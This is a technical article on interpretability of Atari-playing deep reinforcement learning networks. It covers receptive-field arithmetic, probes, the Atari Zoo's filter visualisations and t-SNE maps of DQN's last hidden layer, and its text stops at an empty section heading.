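# What the layers of Atari-playing neural networks represent: objects, spatial relations and the choice of action

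## The network, the claim and what would count as evidence

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977. Since about 2013 its games have been a standard test for programs that learn by trial and error, because there are dozens of them, they differ greatly, and most keep a score. Researchers run the games in an emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, which gives a program the picture on the screen and accepts a joystick move. The program, or agent, tries moves, gains or loses points, and adjusts itself to gain more. This is reinforcement learning. It is called deep reinforcement learning when a neural network of several layers turns the pictures into moves.

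An Atari-playing agent is not told what a ball or a submarine is, but it learns to return the ball and shoot the submarine. Researchers want to know how the network gets from pixels to a move. On a common account, the low layers detect the objects on the screen and the higher layers encode the spatial relations between them, which guide the choice of action. For example, if the ball is above the paddle, the agent moves the paddle up. This account may well be roughly right, but part of it follows from the network's architecture, before any training, and the rest needs different kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse.

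### From screen to action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the design that most of this work builds on. Its agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, receives colour frames 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It converts each frame to greyscale, reduces it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values.

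At the other end the network has one output for each action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. Write s for the current stack of frames and a for an action. The output Q(s, a) is an estimate of the points the agent will collect from now on if it takes a and plays well afterwards. Later points count for less, by a factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves during training. Suppose a move brings reward r and leads to the next stack s′. Training then adjusts the weights so that Q(s, a) comes closer to

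r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′.

The reward is the change in the score. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the emulator. Mnih and colleagues clipped every gain to 1 and every loss to −1 so that the same settings would work in games with different scoring. The reward doesn't indicate where any object is. If the network comes to represent the ball, either information about the ball helps predict points or the network's wiring would have preserved that information anyway.

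The 2013 network was small, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 256 units. The version that became standard, which Mnih and a larger team published in *Nature* in 2015, has three convolutional layers. The first has 32 filters of 8×8 pixels that move in steps of 4, the second has 64 filters of 4×4 in steps of 2, and the third has 64 filters of 3×3 in steps of 1. A fully connected layer and the outputs follow. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compares seven training methods on this architecture. Some estimate scores as DQN does, while others train a policy network, which maps the screen to an action or to probabilities of actions. A few add an output or split the top of the network into two streams, but the convolutional layers stay the same,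 so what follows about their geometry holds for all seven.

### How much of the screen a unit covers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. At each stop a filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the results, and a negative sum becomes zero. The outputs of one filter, laid out by position, form a map. A filter k pixels wide that moves in steps of t (the stride) across an input n pixels wide makes (n − k)/t + 1 stops. For the standard network that gives maps of these widths:

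- first layer: (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20
- second layer: (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9
- third layer: (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7

The third layer outputs 64 maps of 7×7, or 3,136 values. Every unit in the fully connected layer takes all of them as input.

A unit's receptive field is the patch of the input image that can affect it. For a first-layer unit, this is the 8×8 pixels under the filter. A second-layer unit takes input from a 4×4 block of first-layer positions spaced 4 pixels apart, so its field is 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. Neighbouring second-layer positions are 4 × 2 = 8 pixels apart, and a third-layer unit takes input from a 3×3 block of them, so its field is 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels wide. The input image is 84 pixels on each side, so even the deepest convolutional units each cover less than a fifth of it.

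Comparing these fields with objects in the games requires converting input pixels back to screen pixels. If the whole frame is shrunk to 84×84, each input pixel covers about 1.9 screen pixels horizontally and 2.5 vertically.

| Layer | Map | Receptive field, input pixels | Same patch on the screen, wide × high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 20×20 | 8×8 | 15×20 |
| Second convolutional | 9×9 | 20×20 | 38×50 |
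| Third convolutional | 7×7 | 36×36 | 69×90 |
| Fully connected | none | whole input | whole input |

The 2013 agent shrank the frame to 110 rows and then cropped it, so the patch of screen that each convolutional unit covers is almost square. The agent had only two convolutional layers, and their largest receptive field was about 38 by 38 screen pixels.

Most things in the games are small by comparison. In JAXAtari, a re-creation of Atari games in the JAX programming library, the Pong ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 high, and the paddles are 4 by 16. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. JAXAtari makes the player's submarine 16 by 11, an enemy submarine or a diver 8 by 11, a shark 8 by 7 and a missile 8 by 1; according to a comment in the code, these figures come from the console's memory. Sizes in other games are similar. In OCAtari,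 a library that locates objects by reading the memory of the emulated console, the ship in the shooting game Beam Rider is 15 by 13. Delfosse and Gregori's *OCAtari Poster* lists a player figure of 8 by 24 and a projectile of 2 by 3 in a game of platforms and fruit.

A first-layer filter covers 15 by 20 screen pixels, which is big enough for nearly all of these objects. The player's submarine is one pixel too wide and the platform-game figure is slightly too tall, but both fit easily into a second-layer field. Because the filters move four input pixels at a time, an object smaller than a filter may still not fit entirely within any single filter position. An object that covers up to five input pixels in each direction always does, but a Pong paddle, which is six or seven input pixels tall, is sometimes split between two positions.

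Shrinking and greying also remove much of what a human player would use to tell objects apart. The Pong ball ends up about one input pixel wide and less than two high, so a "ball detector" is a detector of bright dots. In JAXAtari's colours the ball is the same white as the walls and the score digits, so only size, shape and movement distinguish it. The two paddles are green and orange on the screen, but the usual greyscale formula gives them brightness values of about 147 and 148 out of 255. A filter has the same weights everywhere, so on a still picture it responds in practically the same way to both paddles. The paddles differ in position, but the network has a separate weight for each location only from the fully connected layer on. A convolutional unit can therefore signal "paddle at this spot", but hardly "the agent's own paddle" unless something else in its patch shows which side it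 is on.

### Two paddles and a ball

In Pong, the sizes of the receptive fields determine where the network can first compare the two paddles. The agent controls the right paddle and the computer the left, according to the Farama Foundation's guide to the game. In JAXAtari's coordinates, the left paddle occupies screen columns 16 to 20 and the right one 140 to 144. Their inner edges are 120 screen pixels apart, or 63 input pixels. The widest convolutional receptive field is 36 input pixels, so no convolutional unit covers both paddles, however high or low the paddles are. The network can compare them only from the first fully connected layer onward.

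The ball is a different case because it moves between the paddles. Third-layer fields begin at input columns 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 48. Only the fields that begin at 40 or 48 reach the agent's paddle, which sits at about columns 73 to 76. Column 40 of the input corresponds to column 76 of the screen, and the middle of the screen is at 80. So no convolutional unit can relate the ball to the agent's paddle while the ball is in the opponent's half, except in the few pixels nearest the middle.

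Once the ball has crossed the middle, a third-layer unit can cover both the ball and the paddle, provided that they are also within 90 screen pixels of each other vertically. A second-layer unit can cover both only when the ball is past column 107. A first-layer unit can do so only when the ball is past column 130, about ten pixels short of the paddle's face, which is just before it arrives. These limits may be off by a pixel or two because shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels.

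This follows from arithmetic, so training cannot change it. A relation between two things far apart cannot appear before the fully connected layer, but one between things close together can appear much earlier. For example, a shark and the submarine it is about to touch fit easily within one second-layer field, which contradicts the simplest version of the common account.

A trained network may not compute any such relation. A receptive field is an upper limit on the input a unit can use, and the weights over most of it may be close to zero. The wiring allows the fully connected layer to compute the offset between ball and paddle, but the layer may not do so, even in an agent that plays well. For example, it could have one unit for "ball high, paddle low", another for "ball low, paddle high", and a few dozen more for the arrangements in between. These units could support decent Pong without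 any of them tracking the offset, but the agent might fail on an arrangement they don't cover, even if the offset is familiar.

### The claim, stated precisely

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) give an early and careful version of the common account. They write that convolutional layers allow a DQN to detect relationships like "A bullet is near an alien here", and that the fully connected layers on top allow it to represent the same thing "somewhere" on the screen. They also point out that small filters suit the small clumps of pixels that make up objects in early video games. These points concern what the architecture makes possible. Liang and colleagues warn against assuming that the network must discover insightful features for each game, since its structure already contains so much knowledge about such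 games.

A testable claim about trained agents requires definitions of "entity" and "spatial relation". An entity is a thing in the game that moves or can be acted on, such as a ball, a paddle, a submarine or an enemy. The score digits and the bar showing remaining oxygen in Seaquest are not entities, although the oxygen level matters for play. A spatial relation is a fact about two or more entities together. The main ones are easy to compute with OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode*, which lists every object's position and size in pixels and marks the items that belong to the display rather than the playing field. For two entities with centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the vertical offset is y₁ − y₂ and the distance, as OCAtari measures it, is |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|. Contact means that their bounding boxes overlap. Velocity is not a spatial relation in this sense, because it is a property of a single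 entity over time. Even the first layer can detect velocity if the entity stays within a filter's patch, since every filter in that layer takes in all four stacked frames.

The claim then has two halves. The entity half is that units in the convolutional layers, singly or in simple combination, indicate which entities are present and where. The relation half is that the last hidden layer, the one just before the outputs, encodes spatial relations more directly than the convolutional layers do, and that the network scores or chooses its actions on that basis. (In the standard network the last hidden layer is also the first fully connected one, so there is no intermediate stage in which relations could build up gradually.)

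Either half of the claim can be true without the other. A network might have excellent submarine detectors but a top layer that responds to memorised arrangements. Another network might compute the offset from ball to paddle very well even though the ball's position is spread over many filters and no single unit is recognisable as a ball detector.

### Three grades of evidence

The claim that the third convolutional layer represents the height of the ball in Pong could mean three different things.

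One is that somebody can read the ball's height out of the layer. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to do this. An experimenter records the layer's activations h over many frames and takes the ball's true height from the console's memory. That memory holds only 1,024 bits but, as Petroski Such and colleagues note, contains the full state of the game. The experimenter then fits a weighted sum w·h + b to the true height and tests its predictions on new frames. If the predictions are good, the layer encodes the height.

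The probe has to be simple because the stacked frames already contain every position and relation visible on the screen, and a strong enough model could read the offset between ball and paddle from raw pixels. A layer can only preserve or lose the information it receives, but it can make a quantity easier to read. Relations need care even with a simple probe, because an offset is one height minus another. If weighted sums of a layer's activations recover both heights, the difference between those sums is also a weighted sum, and it recovers the offset.

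A second meaning of the claim is that training produced the representation of the ball's height. A network with random weights also responds differently to a ball at the top and a ball at the bottom, because its filters cover them at different positions. A probe may do well on that network too, so its success on a trained one may be due more to convolution than to learning. The control is to run the same probe on the same architecture before training and compare the results. Petroski Such and colleagues included an untrained copy in their collection for this general kind of comparison.

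The third meaning is that the agent's action depends on the height encoded in that layer. To test this, the experimenter has to change something and observe what the agent does. Reading information from the network with a probe doesn't show that the action depends on it. For example, a probe might well recover the score digits at the top of Pong's screen, but the right paddle movement is the same at 3–2 as at 2–3.

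The answers to these three questions can differ. Convolutional layers with random filters may preserve the ball's position well enough for a trained layer above them to use it in choosing actions. The action would then depend on the position, even though training did not put it into the convolutional layers. A quantity can also affect the action without being readable by a linear probe, if the layer encodes it in a form that no weighted sum recovers. In its strongest form, the common account requires a yes to all three questions, for entities in the low layers and for relations in the high ones.

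The available methods bear on these questions unequally:

- Pictures of filters, and images built by optimisation to excite a unit as strongly as possible (activation maximisation), show what pattern a unit responds to. So do films of the units' activity during play and patches of real game screens that strongly excite a unit, the two tools with which Petroski Such and colleagues picked out a submarine-detecting unit in a Seaquest agent. None of these shows whether the layers above make use of the unit.
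- Probes show what a layer encodes and, with an untrained network beside them, how much of that training added.
- Saliency maps mark the parts of the screen to which the network's output is most sensitive under a given method, though a bright patch over the ball leaves open whether the ball's own position matters or its distance from the paddle.
- Interventions test dependence directly: a change to the game shows whether behaviour depends on the thing changed, and a change to the activations shows whether it depends on what that layer carries.

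Interventions are the strongest of these kinds of evidence, but they can be hard to interpret when they produce images unlike any the network saw in training. Suppose an experimenter moves the opponent's paddle to a place where it never stands in normal play, and the agent then misses the ball. The agent may have relied on the opponent's position, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted its network for reasons unrelated to the opponent.

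## Filters and units at each depth: the Atari Zoo

The Atari Zoo is a collection of trained game-playing networks, with software for looking inside them. Petroski Such and colleagues presented it in 2018 and published the final paper in 2019. At the time, researchers mostly compared training methods by score, partly because few could afford to train dozens of agents just to study them. The Zoo has agents from seven training methods on 55 games, with at least three separately trained networks for each combination of method and game. All the networks have the same standard convolutional layers, so differences between their filters can't come from the architecture.

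| Methods | How training changes the weights | What the network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, Ape-X | Gradients, towards better score estimates | An estimated future score for each action |
| Rainbow | Gradients, towards better score estimates | Probabilities of a range of future scores for each action |
| A2C, IMPALA | Gradients, towards actions that earned more | A probability for each action, and an estimate of how good the situation is |
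| ES, Deep GA | Random changes, with selection of those that score well | One value for each action |

A gradient gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would improve the result. ES and Deep GA, the two evolutionary methods, do not use gradients. Deep GA, for example, keeps a population of 1,000 networks, picks the best 20 and makes randomly altered copies of them.

The team trained networks with five of the seven methods and saved earlier versions of them, including one from before training. The networks for the other two methods, DQN and Rainbow, came from Dopamine, an earlier Google release that had only the finished versions. Each network then played 2,500 steps, and the team stored the screens, the console's memory and the activity of the hidden layers.

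### Three ways to inspect a unit

In a convolutional layer, the team treats a filter and its whole activation map as one unit. The first tool makes videos that show the game next to the activity of every unit in the network. A viewer looks for a map whose bright spot moves with something on the screen. This is quick, but it only finds patterns a person can see.

The second tool searches for the image patches that excite a filter most:

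1. Feed the recorded observations to the network and keep the filter's map for each one.
2. Find the highest value in each map and note its position.
3. Sort the observations by that value.
4. For the top few, mark the patch of the image that produced the value.

The last step relies on the filter's receptive field. In the third layer, the field for the map position in column i and row j (counting from zero) starts 8i pixels from the left edge of the input and 8j pixels from the top. Its area is more than thirty times that of the player's submarine in Seaquest, so a marked patch does not show which of the things inside it activated the filter. Finding out requires comparing many patches or watching the film.

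Activation maximisation, the third tool, doesn't use game screens at all. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the general form. Let x be the input image and f(x) the activation of the chosen unit. The weights stay fixed, and the program changes the image step by step:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel, and η is the step size. For an Atari network, x is the full stack of four frames, which Petroski Such and colleagues initialized with random noise. Gradient ascent ends at a local maximum, so it may miss other images that activate the unit as much or more.

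Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise. The team shifted the image by a few random pixels during the optimisation, which favours patterns that don't depend on exact position. For some images they also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, or penalised bright pixels that did not help to excite the unit. They tuned these settings by hand to improve the quality of the third-layer images from Seaquest. That is reasonable, but a picture that is clearer or looks more like an object isn't necessarily a better description of the unit.

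### The first layer: edges, borders and blinking

The weights of a first-layer filter connect directly to pixels, so one can display them as small pictures. In the networks trained with gradients, some of these pictures look like edge detectors, with a bright band next to a dark one. Petroski Such and colleagues found them less crisp than the edge detectors in image classifiers, perhaps because Atari screens are much simpler than photographs. Images synthesised to excite the first three filters of a DQN and a Rainbow agent in Seaquest also look like edges. These images add little to the pictures of the weights, because a first-layer activation is a weighted sum of pixels and the image that excites it most is essentially a copy of the weights.

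The patch search gave more specific results for two first-layer filters of a Rainbow agent in Seaquest. One filter responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, whatever was happening in the game. A filter has the same weights everywhere, so it can do this only by responding to something fixed in the picture, such as the edge of the screen. The team suggests that later filters might use this response as a reference point for locating objects. This is a guess, and the fully connected layer wouldn't need such a reference point because it has a separate weight for every location.

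The other filter responded to blinking. In Seaquest the oxygen meter blinks when it runs low, and the submarine can blink before its air runs out. A filter has to compare frames to detect blinking, because a blinking object is present in one frame and missing from the next. The filter doesn't seem to distinguish a blinking submarine from a blinking meter, even though only the submarine is an entity.

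The weights also show how much each filter draws on older frames. The team averaged the absolute size of the weights on each of the four frames and scaled the results so that the newest frame equalled 1. Older frames had smaller weights in the gradient-trained networks they measured (Ape-X, Rainbow, DQN and A2C), but the evolved networks showed no such trend. The ratio of old to new also varies between games, and this variation seems meaningful. When the team ranked the games by how heavily DQN weights older frames, three of the top four were among the eight games that Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin had earlier identified, by a different method, as those where DQN uses memory.

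There is decent evidence that training produced the structure in these filters. The team displayed random filters alongside the trained ones, and the random filters lacked it. In the game Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn, their filters looked more random across repeated runs. The structure therefore seems to appear only when the agent makes progress. However, this evidence comes from looking at pictures of the filters, and the team did not measure how edge-like a filter is.

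The first-layer filters that the Atari Zoo team describes respond to edges, a fixed location and blinking, not to particular objects. A "shark filter" or a "diver filter" was possible in this layer, because each filter covers enough of the screen to hold most Atari objects. The team describes no individual filter from the second layer.

### A filter that follows the submarine

The best-known result concerns a third-layer filter in an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest. In a film of the agent, the team noticed that the filter's brightest spot moved with the player's submarine. They ran the patch search on the filter, and the six strongest responses came from patches containing the submarine. *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), the team's article for the website of their employer, Uber, adds a third check, an image synthesised for the filter. The image was tiled with blobs that resemble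 the submarine, and when the team fed it back into the network, the filter was active across its entire map. The tiling is expected, because an image that excites the whole map has to repeat the preferred pattern.

In the Uber article, the team admits that each of these findings would be anecdotal on its own, but argues that together they justify confidence.

The film is the strongest evidence, because the bright spot kept following the submarine as the surroundings changed. The patches are consistent with it, but there are only six. Feeding the synthetic image back adds almost no evidence, because the program built that image to excite this filter.

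The team also describes the filter as the network recognising its own "virtual body", which is more than the evidence shows. The player's submarine is twice as wide as an enemy submarine, so a filter for large submarine shapes would behave in the same way without any information about which one the agent controls. The filter's bright spot also locates the submarine only roughly. Neighbouring positions in the third-layer map are about 15 screen pixels apart horizontally and 20 vertically, which is more than the submarine's height. To get a finer position, a later layer would have to compare the brightness of neighbouring positions or use other filters.

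The team did not find a similar filter in the ES and Deep GA networks, where activity seemed more spread out over many units. This difference may come from how the agents played rather than from evolution itself. In Seaquest, the ES, Deep GA and A2C agents all dived to the bottom and shot until they ran out of oxygen, while the DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X agents had more sophisticated strategies. An agent that stays at the bottom has less use for a filter that tracks its submarine. The difference in first-layer filters probably does come from the training method, because A2C played in the same poor way as the evolved agents and still had structured filters.

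Evolved networks sometimes scored about as well as gradient-trained ones even though their first-layer filters looked less regular, so a network can play well without readable filters.

The team also synthesised images for the first four third-layer filters of a Rainbow agent playing Seaquest, then used the patch search to make sense of some of them. One filter responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to explode from lack of oxygen, and another when it was close to the surface of the water. Since the team took the first four filters in order, finding two that involve the submarine suggests that such filters may be fairly common. For other images, the team could not say what the filter responded to. The third-layer images from Pong show vertical lines and small ball-like dots, but the team warns that this resemblance still needs checking.

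### The fully connected layer and the outputs

Evidence from the top of the network matters most for spatial relations, but there is much less of it. Petroski Such and colleagues show images for the first three units of the fully connected layer in one DQN and one Rainbow agent playing Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic. One of the three Rainbow units appears to capture the lanes.

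This finding rests on a single synthetic image. The patch search doesn't help here, because a fully connected unit takes input from the whole screen. Lanes are part of the background, so a unit that responds to them encodes neither an entity nor a relation between entities, unless it also responds to where the cars are relative to the chicken. Freeway is also a poor test, because an agent that always presses "up" gets about 65 percent of the best possible score without using the picture (Norton, 2026, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

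For the output layer, the team synthesised images for the first output of a DQN and a Rainbow agent in Seaquest. The Rainbow image seems to show the submarine's location and the seabed. The DQN image was unreadable, whether they maximised or minimised the output. However, DQN's first output is the estimated score of one action, while Rainbow's is the probability that the future score will be low, so the Rainbow image shows what the network associates with a low score. Neither image shows why the agent would choose one action over another. Showing that would require maximising the difference between two actions' estimates.

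Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal had the same trouble with DQN in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). They tried activation maximisation with several kinds of regularisation, including blurring, shifting, rotating and cropping, but the images still looked nothing like the game. They attributed this to the network's features being too simple to reconstruct a game screen. Another hypothesis is that features become readable only when an agent trains on varied levels.

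Rupprecht and colleagues restricted the search to plausible screens. They trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 frames from the game to turn a list of 100 numbers into a game screen, and then optimised those numbers instead of the pixels. An ordinary generator tended to leave out small objects. In Pong, an agent that scored 14 on real frames scored −8 on the generator's copies, where the ball was mostly missing. They therefore gave more weight to the parts of the screen the agent was sensitive to, and trained the generator so that the agent's outputs on a copy matched its outputs on the original. With both changes, the agent scored 14 on the copies too.

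This method revealed a flaw in a Seaquest agent. When the researchers searched for synthetic screens that gave each action a high estimate, many showed very little oxygen, even for actions other than going up. Going up is the only sensible move when the air is running out, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to resurface. They then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

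For another Seaquest agent, they searched for screens that could turn out either very well or very badly. The screens they found showed low oxygen or enemies close to the submarine. This hints that the agent's output depends on a spatial relation, the distance between enemies and the submarine. The evidence is weak because enemies often come close in ordinary play and the generator imitates ordinary screens. The result also concerns the output as a whole, so it doesn't identify a unit or layer that encodes distance.

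### What this means for entities and relations

The Atari Zoo supports the common account's claim that low layers detect entities, if "low layers" means all the convolutional layers together. The clearest entity detector is in the highest convolutional layer, and the filters described in the lowest one respond to simpler things.

No one has shown that any unit in the Zoo encodes a spatial relation between entities. The nearest candidate is the Rainbow filter that responds when the submarine is near the surface. The surface isn't an entity, but the filter may well combine two things in a particular arrangement, as a detector for "shark next to submarine" would. It is in a convolutional layer, where we would not expect it under the common account. Nobody has tested whether it needs both the submarine and the surface or would respond to either alone.

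The team found no relation unit, but this is weak evidence against the account because they closely examined so few units at the top of the network. A relation could also be spread over many units, and looking at them one at a time would then miss it.

Another problem with the patch search is that a unit's strongest responses may reveal little about the rest of what it does. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a good explanation should describe which inputs excite a unit and which do not. The six submarine patches show only inputs that excite the unit. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this matters in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that excited a unit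 most accounted for only 0.26 percent of its total effect, and the top tenth of images for 31 percent. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker responses were to dog-like animals.

Atari networks are much smaller and their screens are simpler, so the numbers may differ, but the same thing could easily happen. The submarine filter might respond weakly to sharks or divers, and the fully connected layer would receive those weak responses too.

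One could test whether the agent uses the submarine filter by setting it to zero and seeing whether the agent still steers properly, but the team did not report doing this. They did add random noise to the convolutional weights, and scores fell as the noise increased, but the noise disturbed all the filters at once. They also did not report looking for a submarine filter in an untrained network. That comparison would be useful because a random filter might happen to respond to large bright shapes.

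### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Zoo's patch search and synthetic images on Atari agents. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) credit the Zoo with making large-scale comparisons of agents possible, but object that it left open how to check whether an explanation is true. Some recent work instead builds interpretable parts into the agent. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), for instance, uses masks that mark regions of the screen and relies on visual inspection to assess how well they fit the objects.

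*Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025) examines hidden activity in a simplified version of Breakout. The network receives a possible action as part of its input, and its units are most active when that action would catch the ball. As the title indicates, the method calculates an action's value from the size of the activations, so training directly rewards large activations for good actions. The pattern therefore need not mean that the units represent a relation between ball and paddle.

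The closest successor is a study by Norton, an independent researcher, who removed units from the fully connected layers of agents in four games. In most of his agents, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights and only the layers above them learned. Many of the 64 units in the first fully connected layer of these agents stayed inactive. When he set all the active ones to zero, Pong agents lost every point. However, almost no information about the screen reaches the output without those units, so this result is less informative than it seems.

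Norton analysed one Pong agent that played at expert level with only three active units in that layer. Two of them mainly distinguished between moving up, moving down and staying still. The third carried almost no information about which action to take but tracked the expected score, and removing it alone cut the agent's result from +19.4 to +7.4. The submarine filter was never tested this way. Three units would have to combine a lot of information about the ball and the paddles, so they would be a good place to look for the offset between ball and paddle. Norton compared them with the agent's actions and expected score, but not with the positions of the objects. The agent also trained on a version of Pong without randomness, where it could have memorised sequences of moves instead of tracking the ball.

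## What the deepest layers treat as similar: state maps and human brain recordings

The standard network has 512 units in its last hidden layer, and inspecting a few of them reveals little about the whole layer. Researchers can instead compare all 512 activations across game screens to see which screens produce similar patterns. When two very different screens produce nearly the same pattern, the network has discarded most of the difference between them. It can also amplify a difference of a few pixels into very different patterns. Researchers have used this method to draw maps of the layer and to compare the network with the brains of people playing the same games.

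### How to map the last hidden layer

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped this layer in DQN agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They worked in five steps:

1. Train an agent and let it play, with occasional random moves.
2. For 120,000 states of the game, record the 512 activations, the screen, the agent's estimates and its action.
3. Reduce the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most.
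4. Turn each state into a point on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar states close together.
5. Colour the points by the agent's estimate of future score, or by a game variable such as the number of bricks left, and look for patches of one colour.

The team wrote programs to extract the game variables from the screen. Clicking on a point shows its game screen, so a person can check what the states in a cluster have in common.

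In step 4, let hᵢ be the (reduced) activations for state i and yᵢ its position on the map. The method computes how strongly two states count as neighbours, first in the network and then on the map:

- in the network: pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²), averaged over the two directions
- on the map: qᵢⱼ ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

It then moves the points to make the sum of pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) as small as possible. A term in this sum is large when two states are close neighbours in the network but far apart on the map. Placing two dissimilar states side by side adds much less to the sum. The width σᵢ varies so that each state has about the same number of effective neighbours, which Zahavy and colleagues set to 30.

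A t-SNE map therefore shows fairly reliably which states are close neighbours, but it is much less reliable about everything else. A tight group and a loose group can appear the same size, and the width of the gap between two clusters means little. Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024) add in *Rastermap*, a paper on visualising large neural recordings, that real clusters can be hard to tell from artefacts of the method. When they used t-SNE to sort simulated neurons along a line, it tended to split groups that belonged together and put the pieces far apart.

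Two more problems are specific to maps of Atari agents. First, successive states of a game are almost identical, so many of a state's 30 neighbours may just be the moments before and after it, and a cluster can partly reflect a continuous stretch of play. Second, step 3 can remove a quantity that matters for the action but changes the activations only slightly.

The colours need care too. In the standard DQN, each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, Q(s, a) = w·h + b, with separate weights for each action. For two states s and s′ with activations h and h′, it follows that

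|Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h − h′‖.

States with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same estimated scores. This is true of any network with this design, even an untrained one, so smooth patches of value on a map don't show that the network has learned anything. Patches that follow a game variable are more informative.

### Breakout: the tunnel and the ball

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks at the top. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then gets above the bricks and keeps destroying them, and the player can't lose it while it stays there.

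Game states on the Breakout map clustered by whether the tunnel was open and where the ball was. Before the tunnel was open, Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters. In one, the ball was heading for the tunnel, in another it was on the right side of the screen, and in the third it was bouncing back after hitting bricks in the tunnel. The agent's estimate of future score rose as the tunnel got deeper and peaked when it opened. After that, the states clustered by whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

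"Ball above the bricks" is a spatial relation, since the ball can act on bricks, but because the bricks never move, it is the same as "ball near the top of the screen", and the map can't distinguish the two. The horizontal offset between paddle and ball should guide the paddle. The team extracted both positions but described no cluster that follows the offset.

The team calls the digging phase an option, meaning a piece of behaviour with its own start and end, and attributes DQN's success to its learning hierarchies of such behaviours by itself. Their evidence is that once the agent entered the digging clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was open, and that it always left through a single point on the map. In other words, it moved between the two groups of clusters in only one direction. However, destroyed bricks don't come back until the player clears the screen, so play can only go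 from "no tunnel" to "tunnel". Any map that separates these two situations would show one-way movement, whether or not the agent has learned a hierarchy.

A small extra cluster came from a bug in the emulator, which sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is fully open. The agent gave these states the same high estimates as the open-tunnel states. The team concludes that the representation follows the game's dynamics and not only the pixels. That may be right, but the pixels also clearly show when the ball is above the wall, so they could explain the similar estimates.

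### Seaquest and Pac-Man: oxygen, divers and bricks

The Seaquest map was divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver on board. A collected diver appears as only a few pixels on the screen, but it changes what the agent should do, because surfacing with a diver refills the oxygen and surfacing without one loses a life. The agent's last hidden layer separated screens that differed in this way, even though they look almost identical.

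With a diver on board, the agent kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low, then surfaced to refill. Zahavy and colleagues could identify the refuelling cluster by its rainbow colours, because the oxygen level rises quickly there. Without a diver, the agent had learned not to surface completely, so it rose to just below the surface and kept shooting.

The agent still understood divers poorly. It never held more than two, although the big bonus requires six, and having one on board did not raise its estimate of future score. The team infers from a few saliency maps that the agent sometimes mistook a diver for an enemy and shot at it. So although the layer distinguished states with a diver on board from states without one, the agent may not have reliably distinguished divers in the water from enemies.

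In Pac-Man, where the player eats its way through a maze while ghosts chase it, the clusters corresponded to the number of bricks (the dots of the arcade game) left to eat. States in the same cluster shared a pattern of remaining bricks and a player location. The agent collected the four bonus bricks at very specific times and in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left and ending at the top left. One cluster contained states in which the player was hiding from the ghosts in the top-left corner.

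For Pac-Man, the team also computed a true spatial relation, the distance between the player and the nearest ghost. They reported clear divisions by bricks and by estimated score, but none by this distance. This is weak evidence against the common account's claim about spatial relations, because a map shows only the few variables that dominate the layer. The distance to a ghost could change the activations in every cluster without forming a separate cluster.

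The maps also show that the layer kept details that don't matter for play:

- In Seaquest, states with a three-digit score and states with a four-digit score were in different zones.
- At the start of a game, the network receives blank frames in place of the missing earlier ones. These states formed their own zones, and the agent's estimates for them were wrong.
- After the submarine's destruction, separate clusters contained the states in which it appeared in black and white, those in which drops had replaced it, and those in which it had vanished.

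It is hard to know how much of this came from training, because the team did not report a map of an untrained network or of the raw pixels. Eating bricks in Pac-Man changes many pixels, so a pixel map might well show similar clusters. The collected diver in Seaquest is better evidence of training's effect, because the two cases differ by only a few pixels.

### Sorting units instead of states

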